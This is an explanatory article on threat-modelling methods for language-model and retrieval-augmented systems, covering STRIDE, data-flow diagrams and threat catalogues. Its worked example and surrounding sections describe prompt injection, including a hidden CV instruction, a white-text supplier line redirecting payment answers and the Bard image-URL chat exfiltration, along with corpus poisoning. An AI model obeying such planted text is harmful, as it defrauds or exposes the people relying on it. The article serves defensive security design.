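# Threat modelling methods for language-model and retrieval-augmented systems

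## What threat modelling is and how a retrieval-augmented system works

Threat modelling means working out, usually at the design stage, what could go wrong with a system's security. The resulting threat model describes the system, lists the threats analysts found, and gives a planned response to each. Papers that present new attacks often use "threat model" more narrowly, to mean the attacker's assumed capabilities.

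Microsoft engineers did much of the early work on threat modelling, from about 1999. Security teams now also apply it to software built on large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Many of these applications use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents from a store and adds them to the model's input before the model answers.

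### The four questions

The consultant Adam Shostack organises threat modelling around four questions in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024). Different tools help with different questions.

| Question | What helps to answer it |
|---|---|
| What are we working on? | A diagram of the system, which people or software can draw |
| What can go wrong? | Lists of threat types, threat catalogues, and programs that generate threats |
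| What are we going to do about it? | Countermeasures in catalogues, and recommendations in generated threat reports |
| Did we do a good job? | Expert review, and comparison with a human threat model or with known vulnerabilities |

Shostack refined the wording between 2006 and 2014, and small changes to it matter. A team that asks what it is "building" tends to reopen the whole product, including parts that are hard to change, while "working on" keeps the team focused on the part in progress. Asking what to "do about it" rather than how to "fix" it lets the team consider accepting a threat or redesigning the feature.

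With a rule-based program such as Microsoft's *Threat modeling tool*, the analyst draws the diagram and the program generates threats from it, so the analyst still has to describe the system correctly. Generators built on language models often start from a written description instead, and attempt all of Shostack's questions except the last, "Did we do a good job?" A program can check that a diagram exists and that the list of threats is not empty, but these checks don't establish whether the threats are the right ones. A "good job" can mean an effective one or an efficient one, so a quick method that finds fewer threats may still be worth using.

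### Diagrams and threat types

Threat modellers usually draw the system as a data-flow diagram (DFD), though Shostack also accepts state machines and message sequence diagrams. A DFD has four kinds of element, which Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* defines by function. *Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Ward and Harguess, 2025) analyses a chat assistant that answers employees' questions from company policies, procedures and product manuals, and this system can illustrate the four kinds.

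- An external entity is a person or system outside the team's direct control, such as the employee who asks a question.
- A process receives data and changes it or sends it on, as the assistant's web service does.
- A data store holds data, permanently or for a while. The database of company documents is one.
- A data flow is movement between the other elements, for instance the question on its way from the employee to the web service.

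The diagram also needs trust boundaries, which are lines where data or control passes between parts that deserve different degrees of trust, such as the point where an employee's laptop connects over the internet to the company network. Shostack (2026) writes in *PHANTOM-B* that diagrams of systems with language models need no new symbols. However, using a language model to draw the diagram makes it easy to produce a poor one. One of Shostack's students judged a diagram drawn by a language model "pretty good" although it had no trust boundaries.

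STRIDE is a list of six threat types that helps analysts identify specific threats from a diagram. Microsoft used to ask its teams to brainstorm, but found that some structure worked much better. While at Microsoft, Shostack published a chart that pairs each type with the security property it violates, and the examples below follow that chart.

| Threat type | Property violated | Meaning | Example |
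|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Impersonating a person or thing | A website poses as microsoft.com |
| Tampering | Integrity | Changing data or code | Someone alters a packet crossing a network |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Denying an action | A user falsely denies sending an email |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Exposing information to people with no right to it | A customer list appears on a public website |
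| Denial of service | Availability | Stopping or degrading a service | An attacker crashes a website |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Gaining powers without permission | A limited user becomes an administrator |

In the most systematic version, analysts consider which threat types apply to each element of the diagram. Two careful analysts can still classify the same threat differently, because definitions of the types vary. Microsoft's current documentation describes spoofing as the illegal use of another user's login details, which is narrower than the chart's wording. A forged memo in the finance director's name is spoofing under the chart's definition but arguably not under the newer one.

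### Threat, weakness, vulnerability and risk

Threat, weakness, vulnerability and risk have distinct meanings in security. Most definitions in the *threat* entry from NIST, the US standards agency, describe a threat as a circumstance or event that could harm an organisation or individuals through an information system. MITRE's *CWE Glossary*, which accompanies a public list of software and hardware flaws, defines a weakness as a condition that could contribute to vulnerabilities under certain circumstances. A vulnerability is a flaw, resulting from a weakness, that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. NIST's *risk* entry defines risk as a combination of how bad the harm would be and how likely it is.

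In the staff assistant example, the weakness is that the software accepts documents without checking who wrote them. This creates a vulnerability in the deployed system if an outside supplier can upload files to the folder that the assistant searches. The threat is that someone plants a false payment instruction there, and the risk depends on how likely that is and how much money could be misdirected.

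A design can face threats before any code exists, but only something already built can have a vulnerability. Testing whether a method finds known vulnerabilities is different from testing whether it lists plausible threats. Official definitions don't always clarify the term "threat". NIST's glossary gives more than a dozen wordings of its definition, and one of them, the likelihood or frequency of a harmful event, is closer to risk.

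### How a retrieval-augmented system answers a question

A RAG system has an offline phase, which prepares the documents, and an online phase, which runs for every question (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) divides the preparation further, because outsiders can reach only part of it directly.

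The system first acquires documents from shared folders, websites, suppliers or user uploads. Preprocessing then extracts clean text, keeps details such as the source and date, and cuts long documents into chunks. A regulatory compliance system in *From Naive RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (2026) uses chunks of 500 to 800 tokens to balance coherent passages with precise retrieval.

Indexing turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers. An embedding model, written as a function *f*, maps chunk *cᵢ* to the vector *eᵢ* = *f*(*cᵢ*). The model is trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that are close together. A vector database stores the vectors alongside the original text.

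Retrieval begins when an employee asks a question. The system converts the question into a vector as well and looks for the chunks with the nearest vectors. The compliance system combines this search with keyword matching, then uses another model to re-rank the results. Prompt assembly joins the best passages to the question and the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. In generation, the language model produces an answer from the whole input.

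In the compliance system, the retrieved text typically runs to 15,000–25,000 tokens, or roughly 20 to 50 passages per answer at that chunk size. Retrieval is deterministic, so the same question brings back the same passages. This makes faults easier to trace, but a harmful passage that ranks well for a question will keep ranking well for it until someone changes the index.

Nouyep and colleagues regard two trust boundaries as essential. The first is where documents enter the system. An attacker may have written these documents, and they can then persist in storage. The second is where retrieved passages enter the prompt. A diagram that shows only the boundary between the user and the application omits both.

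### Prompt injection and corpus poisoning

In a prompt injection, text from a less trusted source causes a model to follow instructions the developer did not intend. Direct prompt injection comes from the user, who might tell the staff assistant to ignore its rules and print its system prompt.

Indirect prompt injection arrives in content that the system retrieves or receives. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The user in such a case may be an innocent victim, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out, so checks on what users type won't catch the attack.

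Corpus poisoning means planting documents in a retrieval store so that they alter later answers. A planted text has to rank highly for the target question and then steer the answer. *PoisonedRAG* (2024), an early demonstration, added five malicious texts per target question to a database of millions and obtained the intended answer 90% of the time. It targeted questions chosen in advance, which is easier than influencing questions the attacker cannot foresee.

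Poisoning and prompt injection overlap but are different attacks. A planted document can contain a false travel allowance and no instructions, while an injected instruction can sit on a web page that the assistant fetches once and never stores. A planted document that contains instructions combines the two attacks. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that a poisoner does not need to alter the model or the user's visible prompt, and that the planted content can persist across many queries. Ward and Harguess also include the case of a well-meaning employee who adds a compromised file to the store and so bypasses the defences an outsider would face.

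### Why the boundary blurs inside a model

Ordinary software can keep instructions apart from data. In a parameterised query, for example, the programmer writes a database command with placeholders and supplies the user's text separately. The database engine never executes that text, even if it contains a command.

A standard language model has no equivalent of the placeholder. The system prompt, the retrieved passages and the question all become tokens in one sequence, and the model predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can label the parts, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats delimiters and role labels as useful practice rather than a hard boundary. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined models' internal states and found one reason why labels fail. The models represent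 text that only sounds like a user's command in much the same way as text that carries the user label.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, proved that models of this kind cannot guarantee perfect prevention from within. Part of the argument concerns how well anyone could tell, from an internal representation alone, whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If both are equally common, the lowest achievable error rate is

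*P* = ½(1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The error reaches zero only when there is no overlap. At the input there always is some, because words such as "the" and "should" occur in instructions and documents alike and receive the same vector in both. For the deeper layers, where context has altered the vectors, the proof assumes an overlap rather than deriving one.

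The theorem does not cover designs that enforce separation, such as separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, or an external program that decides which actions to allow. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment in which two small models were each trained on the same data in two ways, with the system prompt, user text and answer either in one stream or in separate streams. The versions with separate streams resisted injection better without any special security training, which suggests that separation inside the model can help too. The blurring thus comes from a common way of building language models, but not the only way.

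For systems built on standard models, David C recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do. One simple rule is that when a model processes text from a party, the model's privileges should drop to that party's level. On a data-flow diagram, the line around the prompt marks where such a safeguard is needed, because the model does not enforce that boundary itself.

### Coverage and precision

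Threat models are usually judged by two measures. Coverage, or recall, is the share of the threats or vulnerabilities in an answer key that the threat model includes. Precision is the share of its listed threats that are correct.

Suppose the answer key for a system contains 20 threats and a generated report lists 30, of which 12 each match a different threat in the key. Coverage is 12/20, or 60%. If only matches count as correct, precision is 12/30, or 40%.

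Now an expert reads the 18 unmatched entries and decides that nine describe real threats missing from the key. Precision rises to 21/30, or 70%. The key grows to 29 threats, so coverage becomes 21/29, or about 72%, although the report hasn't changed. Any threat missing from both the report and the enlarged key would lower the true coverage by an amount that nobody can calculate.

Precision and coverage are also each easy to inflate alone. A report with one correct entry has perfect precision but only 5% coverage against the original key. A report that lists every attack its author has heard of may cover nearly everything but include many irrelevant entries.

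Measuring coverage or precision requires some form of answer key. Coverage needs the full list of threats as its denominator, while precision only requires someone to judge each entry in the report against a standard. Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025), in *ThreMoLIA*, found no agreed benchmark for threat models and no established measures of their quality.

A better benchmark would not make the answer key for a real system complete. Attackers keep inventing techniques, and Shostack compares the flow of new language-model problems to that of new songs on Spotify. The system also changes as developers add features and data sources. Even if both stayed fixed, analysts could count the same threats differently, because threats have no natural unit. One analyst might list "an attacker alters the document store" as a single threat, while another splits it into five by upload route.

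Researchers therefore use substitutes. Comparing a threat model with a reference written by experts measures how closely it agrees with those experts, including where they overlooked threats. The entries in a list of known vulnerabilities are more certain, but the list omits flaws that nobody has found or disclosed, as well as threats that the designers successfully prevented. Researchers can also plant flaws in a test system, which gives them a complete list of the planted flaws, but the system may have others that its builders introduced by accident.

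## Enumerating threats from a data-flow diagram: a worked example

This worked example uses the staff assistant, with some invented details. Suppliers upload price lists and product manuals through a web portal, and employees add policies and reports. The company runs the language model on its own servers. The model can only write text and has no tools for sending email or paying invoices.

### Drawing the diagram

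The diagram has two external entities, the employee and the supplier, and five processes: ingestion, the indexer, the retriever, the prompt builder and the model. Ingestion receives files and turns them into chunks. Three data stores hold the documents, the vector index and the chat log.

Twelve flows connect these parts. A request and its reply count as one flow, with the arrow pointing the way the useful data travels.

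| Flow | From | To | Carries | Boundary crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Supplier | Ingestion | Supplier's document | A |
| F2 | Employee | Ingestion | Company document | B |
| F3 | Ingestion | Documents | Chunks of text, with source and date | None |
| F4 | Documents | Indexer | Chunks of text | None |
| F5 | Indexer | Vector index | Vectors and their text | None |
| F6 | Employee | Retriever | Question | B |
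| F7 | Vector index | Retriever | Nearest chunks | None |
| F8 | Retriever | Prompt builder | Question and best passages | C |
| F9 | Prompt builder | Model | Complete prompt | None |
| F10 | Model | Employee | Answer | C and B |
| F11 | Model | Chat log | Question and answer | C |
| F12 | Chat log | Prompt builder | Earlier turns of the conversation | C |

Trust boundary A separates outside firms from the company, and B separates employees' devices from the servers. Boundary C surrounds the prompt builder and the model, because stored text becomes part of the model's input there. C applies to text going out as well as text coming in. The security consultant GTKlondike argues in *Threat Modeling LLM Applications* that a model's output deserves as little trust as its input, since anyone who supplies text can influence the output.

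Hernan, Lambert and colleagues give some simple checks for a diagram in *Threat Modeling*, Microsoft's description of the method. Every store needs something that writes to it and something that reads from it, and a process must stand between a person and a store. Their example system, which collects sales figures, at first had no reader for its database because the customer hadn't mentioned one. The same check leads to F12 in the staff assistant. A first sketch might show the chat log only receiving text, but the prompt builder also reads the log so that the assistant can follow a conversation.

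### Seventy-nine questions

Applying STRIDE element by element is called STRIDE-per-element. Hernan and colleagues' table marks the threat types that usually affect each kind of element, and the last two columns below apply the table to the staff assistant.

| Kind of element | S | T | R | I | D | E | Number in diagram | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | ✓ | | ✓ | | | | 2 | 4 |
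| Process | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 5 | 30 |
| Data flow | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | | 12 | 36 |
| Data store | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | | 3 | 9 |

The total is 2×2 + 5×6 + 12×3 + 3×3 = 79. Analysts often add repudiation for stores that hold logs, which brings the total to 80. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling* explains that logs are nearly always the defence against false denials, so an attacker who wants to deny something may flood the log first.

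The ticks come from experience with Microsoft's products. In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, Shostack (2008) traces them to an unpublished analysis of reported vulnerabilities. He says they focus on the kinds of problem for which Microsoft issues updates, and he does not claim that they apply everywhere. He thinks one empty cell, information disclosure by an external entity, describes some privacy problems well. In the staff assistant, pasting a customer's medical details into a question would belong in that cell, but the standard table would not prompt anyone to consider it.

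The 79 questions do not correspond one-to-one with threats. In Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element*, even a tiny diagram produces at least 18 entries, many of them meaningless for the component in question. A single question can also reveal several threats. The staff assistant has 22 elements, and Shostack put the typical range at 10 to 150. A diagram with 150 elements in the same proportions would produce more than 500 questions, so teams need a way to prioritise them.

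Hernan and colleagues suggest giving most attention to the most exposed flows. They still examine flows that stay inside a trust boundary, because the boundary may be in the wrong place or may move later. F9, for example, would cross the boundary if the company replaced its own model with one that an outside provider hosts, and an outsider could then read every complete prompt.

### Eight of the answers

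Filling in the table mechanically produces entries like "User can be spoofed", an example from Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues' *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*. They propose that a useful entry should be specific to the system, give reasons why the threat matters, and point to the design flaw and a remedy. The eight entries below are for the staff assistant and use invented details.

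| Element and threat type | Question | Answer | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier, spoofing | Could someone else upload files as the supplier? | Yes. Each supplier has one shared password, which people who have left the firm may still know. | Give each person an account with a second login step. |
| Supplier, repudiation | Could a supplier deny sending a file? | Yes. The portal records only file names, so a supplier could say that the company changed the contents. | Record the account, the time and a cryptographic fingerprint of each file. |
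| F1, tampering | Could someone alter a document on its way in? | No. The portal accepts only encrypted connections that detect changes. | Test this setting at each release. |
| Ingestion, elevation of privilege | Could a file take control of the process? | Yes. A malformed PDF could exploit a bug in the text extractor and run code that can rewrite the document store. | Run the extractor in isolation, with no network access. |
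| Documents, tampering | Could someone change a stored policy? | Yes. Administrators can edit the store directly, and nothing records the change. | Cut the number of editors and send an alert on direct edits. |
| Model, denial of service | Could someone make it unavailable? | Yes. One employee's script could send thousands of long questions and slow the service for everyone. | Limit the number and length of questions per account. |
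| F10, information disclosure | Could an answer leak data? | Yes. If the chat page loads images from other websites, an image address in the answer can carry the conversation out. | Block images from outside the company. |
| Chat log, repudiation | Could someone remove the record of a question? | Yes. The log keeps the latest 10,000 entries, so a flood of new questions pushes out old ones. | Keep entries for a fixed period and copy them to a separate system. |

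A leak like the one through F10 has happened in practice. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (Brauchler, 2024), written for the security firm NCC Group, describes an exploit against Google's Bard chatbot. A malicious document contained instructions for the model to display an image from the attacker's website and add the chat history to the image's address. The user's browser then sent the history to the attacker when it fetched the image. The staff assistant's diagram has no arrow from the employee's browser to an outside website, so an analyst who followed only the arrows would miss this attack. To show it, the team would have to draw the browser as a separate process.

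### One interaction at a time

STRIDE-per-interaction goes through the same diagram flow by flow. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) defines an interaction as an origin, a destination and what passes between them. For example, when the supplier sends a document to ingestion, the analyst considers the threats to the supplier, ingestion and the document together. A reference chart lists the threat types to consider for each kind of interaction.

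For the staff assistant, this means examining 12 interactions instead of 22 elements, though not necessarily asking fewer questions. If an analyst applied the per-element table to both ends of every flow as well as to the flow itself, F1 would raise 11 questions, with two about the supplier, three about the flow and six about ingestion. F8, which connects two processes, would raise 15. The total across all 12 flows would be 146, nearly double the per-element figure, because each process appears in several interactions. The final count would be lower and would depend on the chart, which removes combinations that make no sense in a given direction. Sion, Wuyts and colleagues note in *Interaction-based Privacy Threat Elicitation* that some users of the interaction method have reported more threats with it, although it was partly intended to reduce the number.

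Sion and colleagues built a chart of this kind for LINDDUN, a relative of STRIDE for privacy threats, and argue that looking at elements in isolation causes three problems. Analysts record the same threat at the source, the flow and the destination, spend time on threats that cannot occur in the direction the data flows, and miss threats when an element plays several roles. For example, a database's results can reveal information about the people it describes, and the queries it receives can reveal information about the people who send them. An analyst who considers the database only once may notice only the first threat. The vector index has the same two roles. Its passages may contain secrets, and a question such as "how much notice do I have to give?" reveals something about the employee to the company.

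The argument for this method is based on reasoning and examples. Controlled comparisons have not shown it to be clearly better, and its chart is harder to learn than the small per-element table.

### A supplier document that nobody alters

A clerk at one of the suppliers wants to divert payments. The clerk logs in with the account that the company provided and uploads a genuine product manual with one extra line in white text. The line instructs any assistant that reads it to give the clerk's own bank account number when someone asks how to pay this supplier.

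The line reaches the employee through eight flows. It arrives over the encrypted connection (F1), and ingestion stores it with the rest of the manual (F3). The indexer reads the chunk (F4) and writes it to the vector index (F5). Months later, someone in accounts asks where to send a payment. The chunk mentions both payment and the supplier's name, so it ranks highly (F7). The retriever passes the chunk to the prompt builder (F8), the model receives it with the rest of the prompt (F9), and the answer gives the clerk's account number (F10).

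The attack succeeds without anyone breaking a rule that the table's tampering and spoofing questions test. No one could tamper with the data in transit on any of these eight flows, and only the authorised processes wrote to the two stores. There is no spoofing either, because the supplier's account is real and its rightful user sent the file.

Asking about elevation of privilege at the model should expose this attack. The company allows suppliers to provide information but never gave them authority to direct the assistant, so a supplier whose text can direct it has gained a privilege. An analyst could easily miss this because the usual example of elevation of privilege is a limited user who becomes an administrator, and no account's rights change in this attack. It is more useful to ask whose text reaches the component, and what that text can cause that its author could not do directly. Lists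 made for language models, such as Shostack's PHANTOM-B, include prompt injection by name.

This kind of blind spot predates language models. In the sales system that Hernan and colleagues analysed, a salesperson could win a prize by submitting the same valid figures twice. The team had already considered tampering on that flow but missed this trick until they consulted a list of standard attacks, which included replaying a valid message. In both cases, the analysts had the general category but needed a concrete attack to see how it applied.

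The attack is harder to classify if the white text in the clerk's document contains no instruction and only states, falsely, that the supplier's account number has changed. Elevation of privilege is then a poor fit, because the model is answering from the documents, as its designers intended. The company had accepted the manual as a source on the supplier's products, but the assistant used it as a source on payments. Shostack described the general problem in 2008: data that has passed a check is trustworthy only for some purposes. To find this version of the attack, the analyst has to ask what the document is a reliable source for. A sensible response would be to take account numbers only from the finance system and have the assistant refer payment questions there.

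### An index that ignores access rights

The second failure involves no attacker. The personnel department uploads a redundancy plan that only five managers may read. Ingestion records the source and date of each chunk but not the list of permitted readers, so the indexer puts the plan in the same index as documents open to all staff. When an employee who is not one of the five managers asks whether a particular office will close, the retriever finds the relevant paragraph and the model summarises it accurately.

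An analyst who asks about information disclosure in the flows and stores can again get reassuring answers. The connections use encryption, so nobody can eavesdrop. Only the indexer and the retriever have passwords for the vector index, so no employee can open it directly. The analyst has to ask whether the retriever could give information to an employee who has no right to read the original. The per-element table does include information disclosure for the retriever, but an analyst who considers the retriever alone may think about its memory or its error messages, because the employee's rights belong to a different element.

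The interaction method has an advantage here because F7 carries passages to the retriever in response to a particular employee's question, and anyone who follows those passages to F10 has to consider that employee. They can then work backwards and find that the rights were lost at F3.

The remedy is to check access outside the model. GTKlondike points out that language models have no concept of authorisation, and recommends treating the model's access to data like an ordinary user's, with the checks at the data source. In the staff assistant, ingestion would attach the reader list to every chunk, and the retriever would discard forbidden chunks before ranking the rest. The retriever would take the employee's identity from the login session, since anyone can type "I am the personnel director" into a question. It should also check current rights, because a manager may change jobs after the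 indexer has run. *When Guardrails Aren't Enough* (Brauchler, 2025), a conference talk about NCC Group's tests of client systems, describes a retrieval system that exposed administrator passwords.

### Whether the diagrams need new symbols

Threat modellers disagree about Shostack's view that ordinary data-flow diagrams need no new symbols for systems like this. GTKlondike's diagram supports his view, because it represents a general application with standard symbols and three trust boundaries. *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* also keeps the ordinary diagram, and expands the set of threats instead of adding symbols.

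Others add symbols for AI-specific parts. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues reviewed eight studies of threat modelling for AI systems in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026). Four add AI assets to the diagram, three use a plain diagram and one doesn't specify. ThreatFinderAI, a method that adds AI assets, has symbols for prompts and pretrained models, among others. To use it, the researchers had to redraw their diagram and then map the threats back to the original, which was mostly straightforward but not always one-to-one. They would like future notations to include third-party software libraries and container images too.

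The staff assistant's diagram shows the model as a process but leaves out where the model came from, a gap the enriched notation would have filled. Standard symbols can show the model's origin using an external entity for the provider, a download process, a store for the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and three flows. These add 2 + 6 + 3 + 9 = 20 questions, including whether someone could tamper with the weights before they arrive, and bring the total to 99. The plain notation can therefore express this threat, but only if the analyst remembers to draw these parts. A palette with a "pretrained model" symbol serves as a reminder.

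Nouyep and colleagues separate document preparation into stages. Standard symbols can also show this separation, since it only requires a more detailed diagram. If the example had a single "indexing" process, F1 would lead into a box that both accepted files from strangers and wrote to the index. Drawing ingestion and the indexer separately shows that an outsider can reach ingestion directly but can reach the indexer only through stored text.

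Neither approach helps much with the two failures above. A special symbol for the prompt might encourage someone to ask who can write to it, which would help with the clerk's document, but it would not show that the redundancy plan has five permitted readers. Both cases lack information attached to the flows. *PriMod4AI* (2026), a method for privacy threats, supplies some of it. It keeps the ordinary diagram and describes each flow in a structured record with its source, destination, type of data, sensitivity and stage in the AI system's life. A sensitivity label on F7 would draw attention to the redundancy plan. The clerk's line would probably still be missed, because the source recorded for F8 is the retriever, the last component to handle the text, and the supplier's name is several steps back.

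*xDECAF* (2026) combines an extended, labelled form of data-flow diagram with a language for writing rules, and software then looks for violations. A rule for the staff assistant might say that text from a supplier must never contribute to an answer about payments. Someone still has to think of the rule and label the diagram correctly.

Evidence on whether richer diagrams produce better results is limited. In Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues' case study, one method with a plain diagram identified prompt injection and another did not, which suggests that the accompanying list of threats mattered more than the symbols. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, in *Finding security threats that matter*, compared STRIDE with an extended version in two industrial case studies. Participants using the extended version found threats at the same rate, but found twice as many high-priority ones. That version also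 changed the order of the analysis and skipped some threat types, so the diagram may not explain the difference.

Shostack is right about the shapes, at least for this example. The case for extension is stronger for labels, and he made it himself in 2008, when he wrote that a language for stating what data has been validated for would be "very useful". He added that such statements were easy for small problems but hard to generalise.

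### Tracking trust along the flows

Brauchler's work for NCC Group offers a way to use such labels. He starts from the principle that a model deserves only as much trust as its least trusted input, which resembles David C's rule about privileges. If a prompt in the staff assistant combines the developer's instructions, an employee's question, a company policy and the clerk's manual, the answer deserves no more trust than the manual, whatever instructions the system prompt contains.

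This becomes a calculation once each author has a list of permitted actions. If *Aᵢ* is the set of actions that the author of text *i* may request, the model should be able to perform only

*A* = *A₁* ∩ *A₂* ∩ … ∩ *Aₙ*,

the actions that every author in the prompt may request. Suppose the company later gives the assistant a tool for booking leave. Employees may book their own leave and suppliers may not, so the tool should be unavailable whenever the prompt contains a supplier's passage. The same calculation works for secrecy. If *Rᵢ* is the set of people who may read passage *i*, the permitted readers of the answer are those who belong to every *Rᵢ*. One restricted paragraph is enough to limit the whole answer to five managers.

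For this to work, the labels have to travel with the text. The ingestion step identifies a file as coming from a supplier, but the indexer has to copy that label to each chunk, and the prompt builder has to read it. The label is easily lost in the chat log. F11 saves the false answer about payments, and F12 puts it back into the prompt when the employee asks the next question. Even if the retriever returns only company policies this time, the conversation still contains text that the clerk influenced, so a design that checked only F8 would switch the leave-booking tool back on too early.

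Brauchler also suggests two ways to search for threats. One is to draw a table with the model's data sources along one side and the places its output goes along the other. In the example from the 2025 talk, pairing a document database with an interface that displays formatted text yields "conversation exfiltration", the image attack on F10. For the staff assistant, pairing supplier documents with the employee's answer would immediately show the analyst the payment fraud, because the table leaves out the intermediate flows.

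The other method is to replace every model on the diagram with an attacker and ask what the attacker could do. In the staff assistant, this attacker could read everything in the prompt, write anything in the answer and leave text in the chat log for later. It could not open the document store, because stored text reaches the prompt only through F8 and F12. The retriever therefore has to remove the redundancy plan before F8. The assumption is harsh for a model that sees only trusted text, and Brauchler allows a more precise version in which the model is treated as an attacker only when it receives untrusted data.

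The defences that follow from this analysis limit what a deceived model can do. In Brauchler's *Analyzing Secure AI Architectures*, one model reads untrusted text and has no tools, while a second has the tools and receives only a placeholder for the first model's output. Ordinary code later replaces the placeholder with the real text for the user to read. If the second model needs a result from the first, the code passes only a restricted type of value, such as a whole number or a choice from a fixed list.

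None of these measures would stop the clerk's fraud. A false account number would pass a check for digits, and the placeholder design would still display it to the employee, who could believe it and pay it. Brauchler regards people as being at little risk from prompt injection, which is fair if the risk is limited to obeying hidden commands. Only the rule about where payment details come from, or a phone call to the supplier, would prevent that payment.

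Tracking trust also has drawbacks. If most useful answers draw on supplier manuals, the assistant will spend most of its time with reduced powers, and a model given only placeholders cannot discuss what they contain. Brauchler reports that these designs have worked in real deployments, and NCC Group has tested dozens of AI applications. This evidence comes from consulting work and does not include a published comparison between teams that tracked trust and teams that used STRIDE alone.

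## General threat catalogues for language-model applications

Analysts using STRIDE's broad categories can miss an attack like the clerk's white text. Threat catalogues give them more concrete descriptions to check against a diagram. The main catalogues for language-model applications differ in what a single entry describes, so analysts ask different questions depending on which one they use.

| Catalogue | Maintainer | What one entry describes | Question for the analyst |
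|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | OWASP, a non-profit software security foundation | A broad class of risk | Does our application have this problem? |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP | A class of risk in systems that act | What changes once the model has tools and memory? |
| ATLAS | MITRE | Something an attacker does | How would an attacker get from one step to the next? |
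| AI Exchange | OWASP | A threat and its controls | At what point could someone attack, and which controls apply? |
| MAESTRO | Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body | A threat to one layer of an agent system | What can go wrong in this layer, or between layers? |
| LINDDUN | Researchers at KU Leuven | A type of privacy threat | What could this do to the people the data describes? |
| PHANTOM-B | Adam Shostack | A topic for discussion | How could this happen in our system? |

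### OWASP's ten risks

OWASP first published its list for language models in 2023. The current edition, OWASP (2026), dates from 3 August 2026. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, it keeps the ten categories of the 2025 edition but moves eight of them.

| 2026 rank | 2025 rank | Entry | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
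| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application exposes confidential data |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or autonomy than its job requires |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | A third-party model, dataset or library has a flaw |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the data or the model |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs, blocks the service or lets someone copy the model |
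| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | False output is credible enough for someone to act on |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | An attacker reads back text meant only for the model |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Retrieval or vector storage leaks or corrupts information |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it |

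The 2026 ranking was the first to use a large body of incident data. ReversingLabs reports 7,714 records, of which 6,639 were clear enough to classify. Incidents counted for only about 25% of the ranking, however, and a vote among practitioners for about 75%, according to Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*.

This weighting matters most for prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes the low count to teams working hard to stop injections, so that few clean examples reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrate the danger. Some databases may also file an injection under its result, such as a data leak. For sensitive information disclosure, the vote and the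 incident counts agree closely.

A general ranking is also a poor guide to one system's priorities. Excessive agency is third on the list but hardly applies to the staff assistant, which has no tools. Vector and embedding weaknesses rank ninth, yet the redundancy plan leaked through the vector index.

OWASP published a separate top ten for agents in December 2025. According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the older list applies when the model is a component of an application, and the agentic list applies when the model can call tools, carry memory between sessions and trigger effects elsewhere. Many real incidents are borderline cases, so OWASP recommends reading both lists. The agentic list would become more relevant to the staff assistant if the company gave it the tool for booking leave.

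### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS follows the structure of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems. A tactic is an attacker's aim at one stage of an attack, such as stealing data. A technique is a way of achieving that aim, and a sub-technique is a more specific version of a technique.

The July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics. Fourteen have counterparts in ATT&CK, and the other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, are specific to AI. MITRE added the newest tactic, Lateral Movement, in October 2025. Its description lists vector databases among the places an intruder may move to, so earlier versions of ATLAS lack a stage relevant to retrieval systems.

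The number of techniques in MITRE ATLAS changes quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques for September 2025. By November there were 84 and 56, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project with 16 organisations, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase, that helped add or develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques by April 2026. MITRE now publishes updates monthly, so a threat model that cites ATLAS should state which release it uses.

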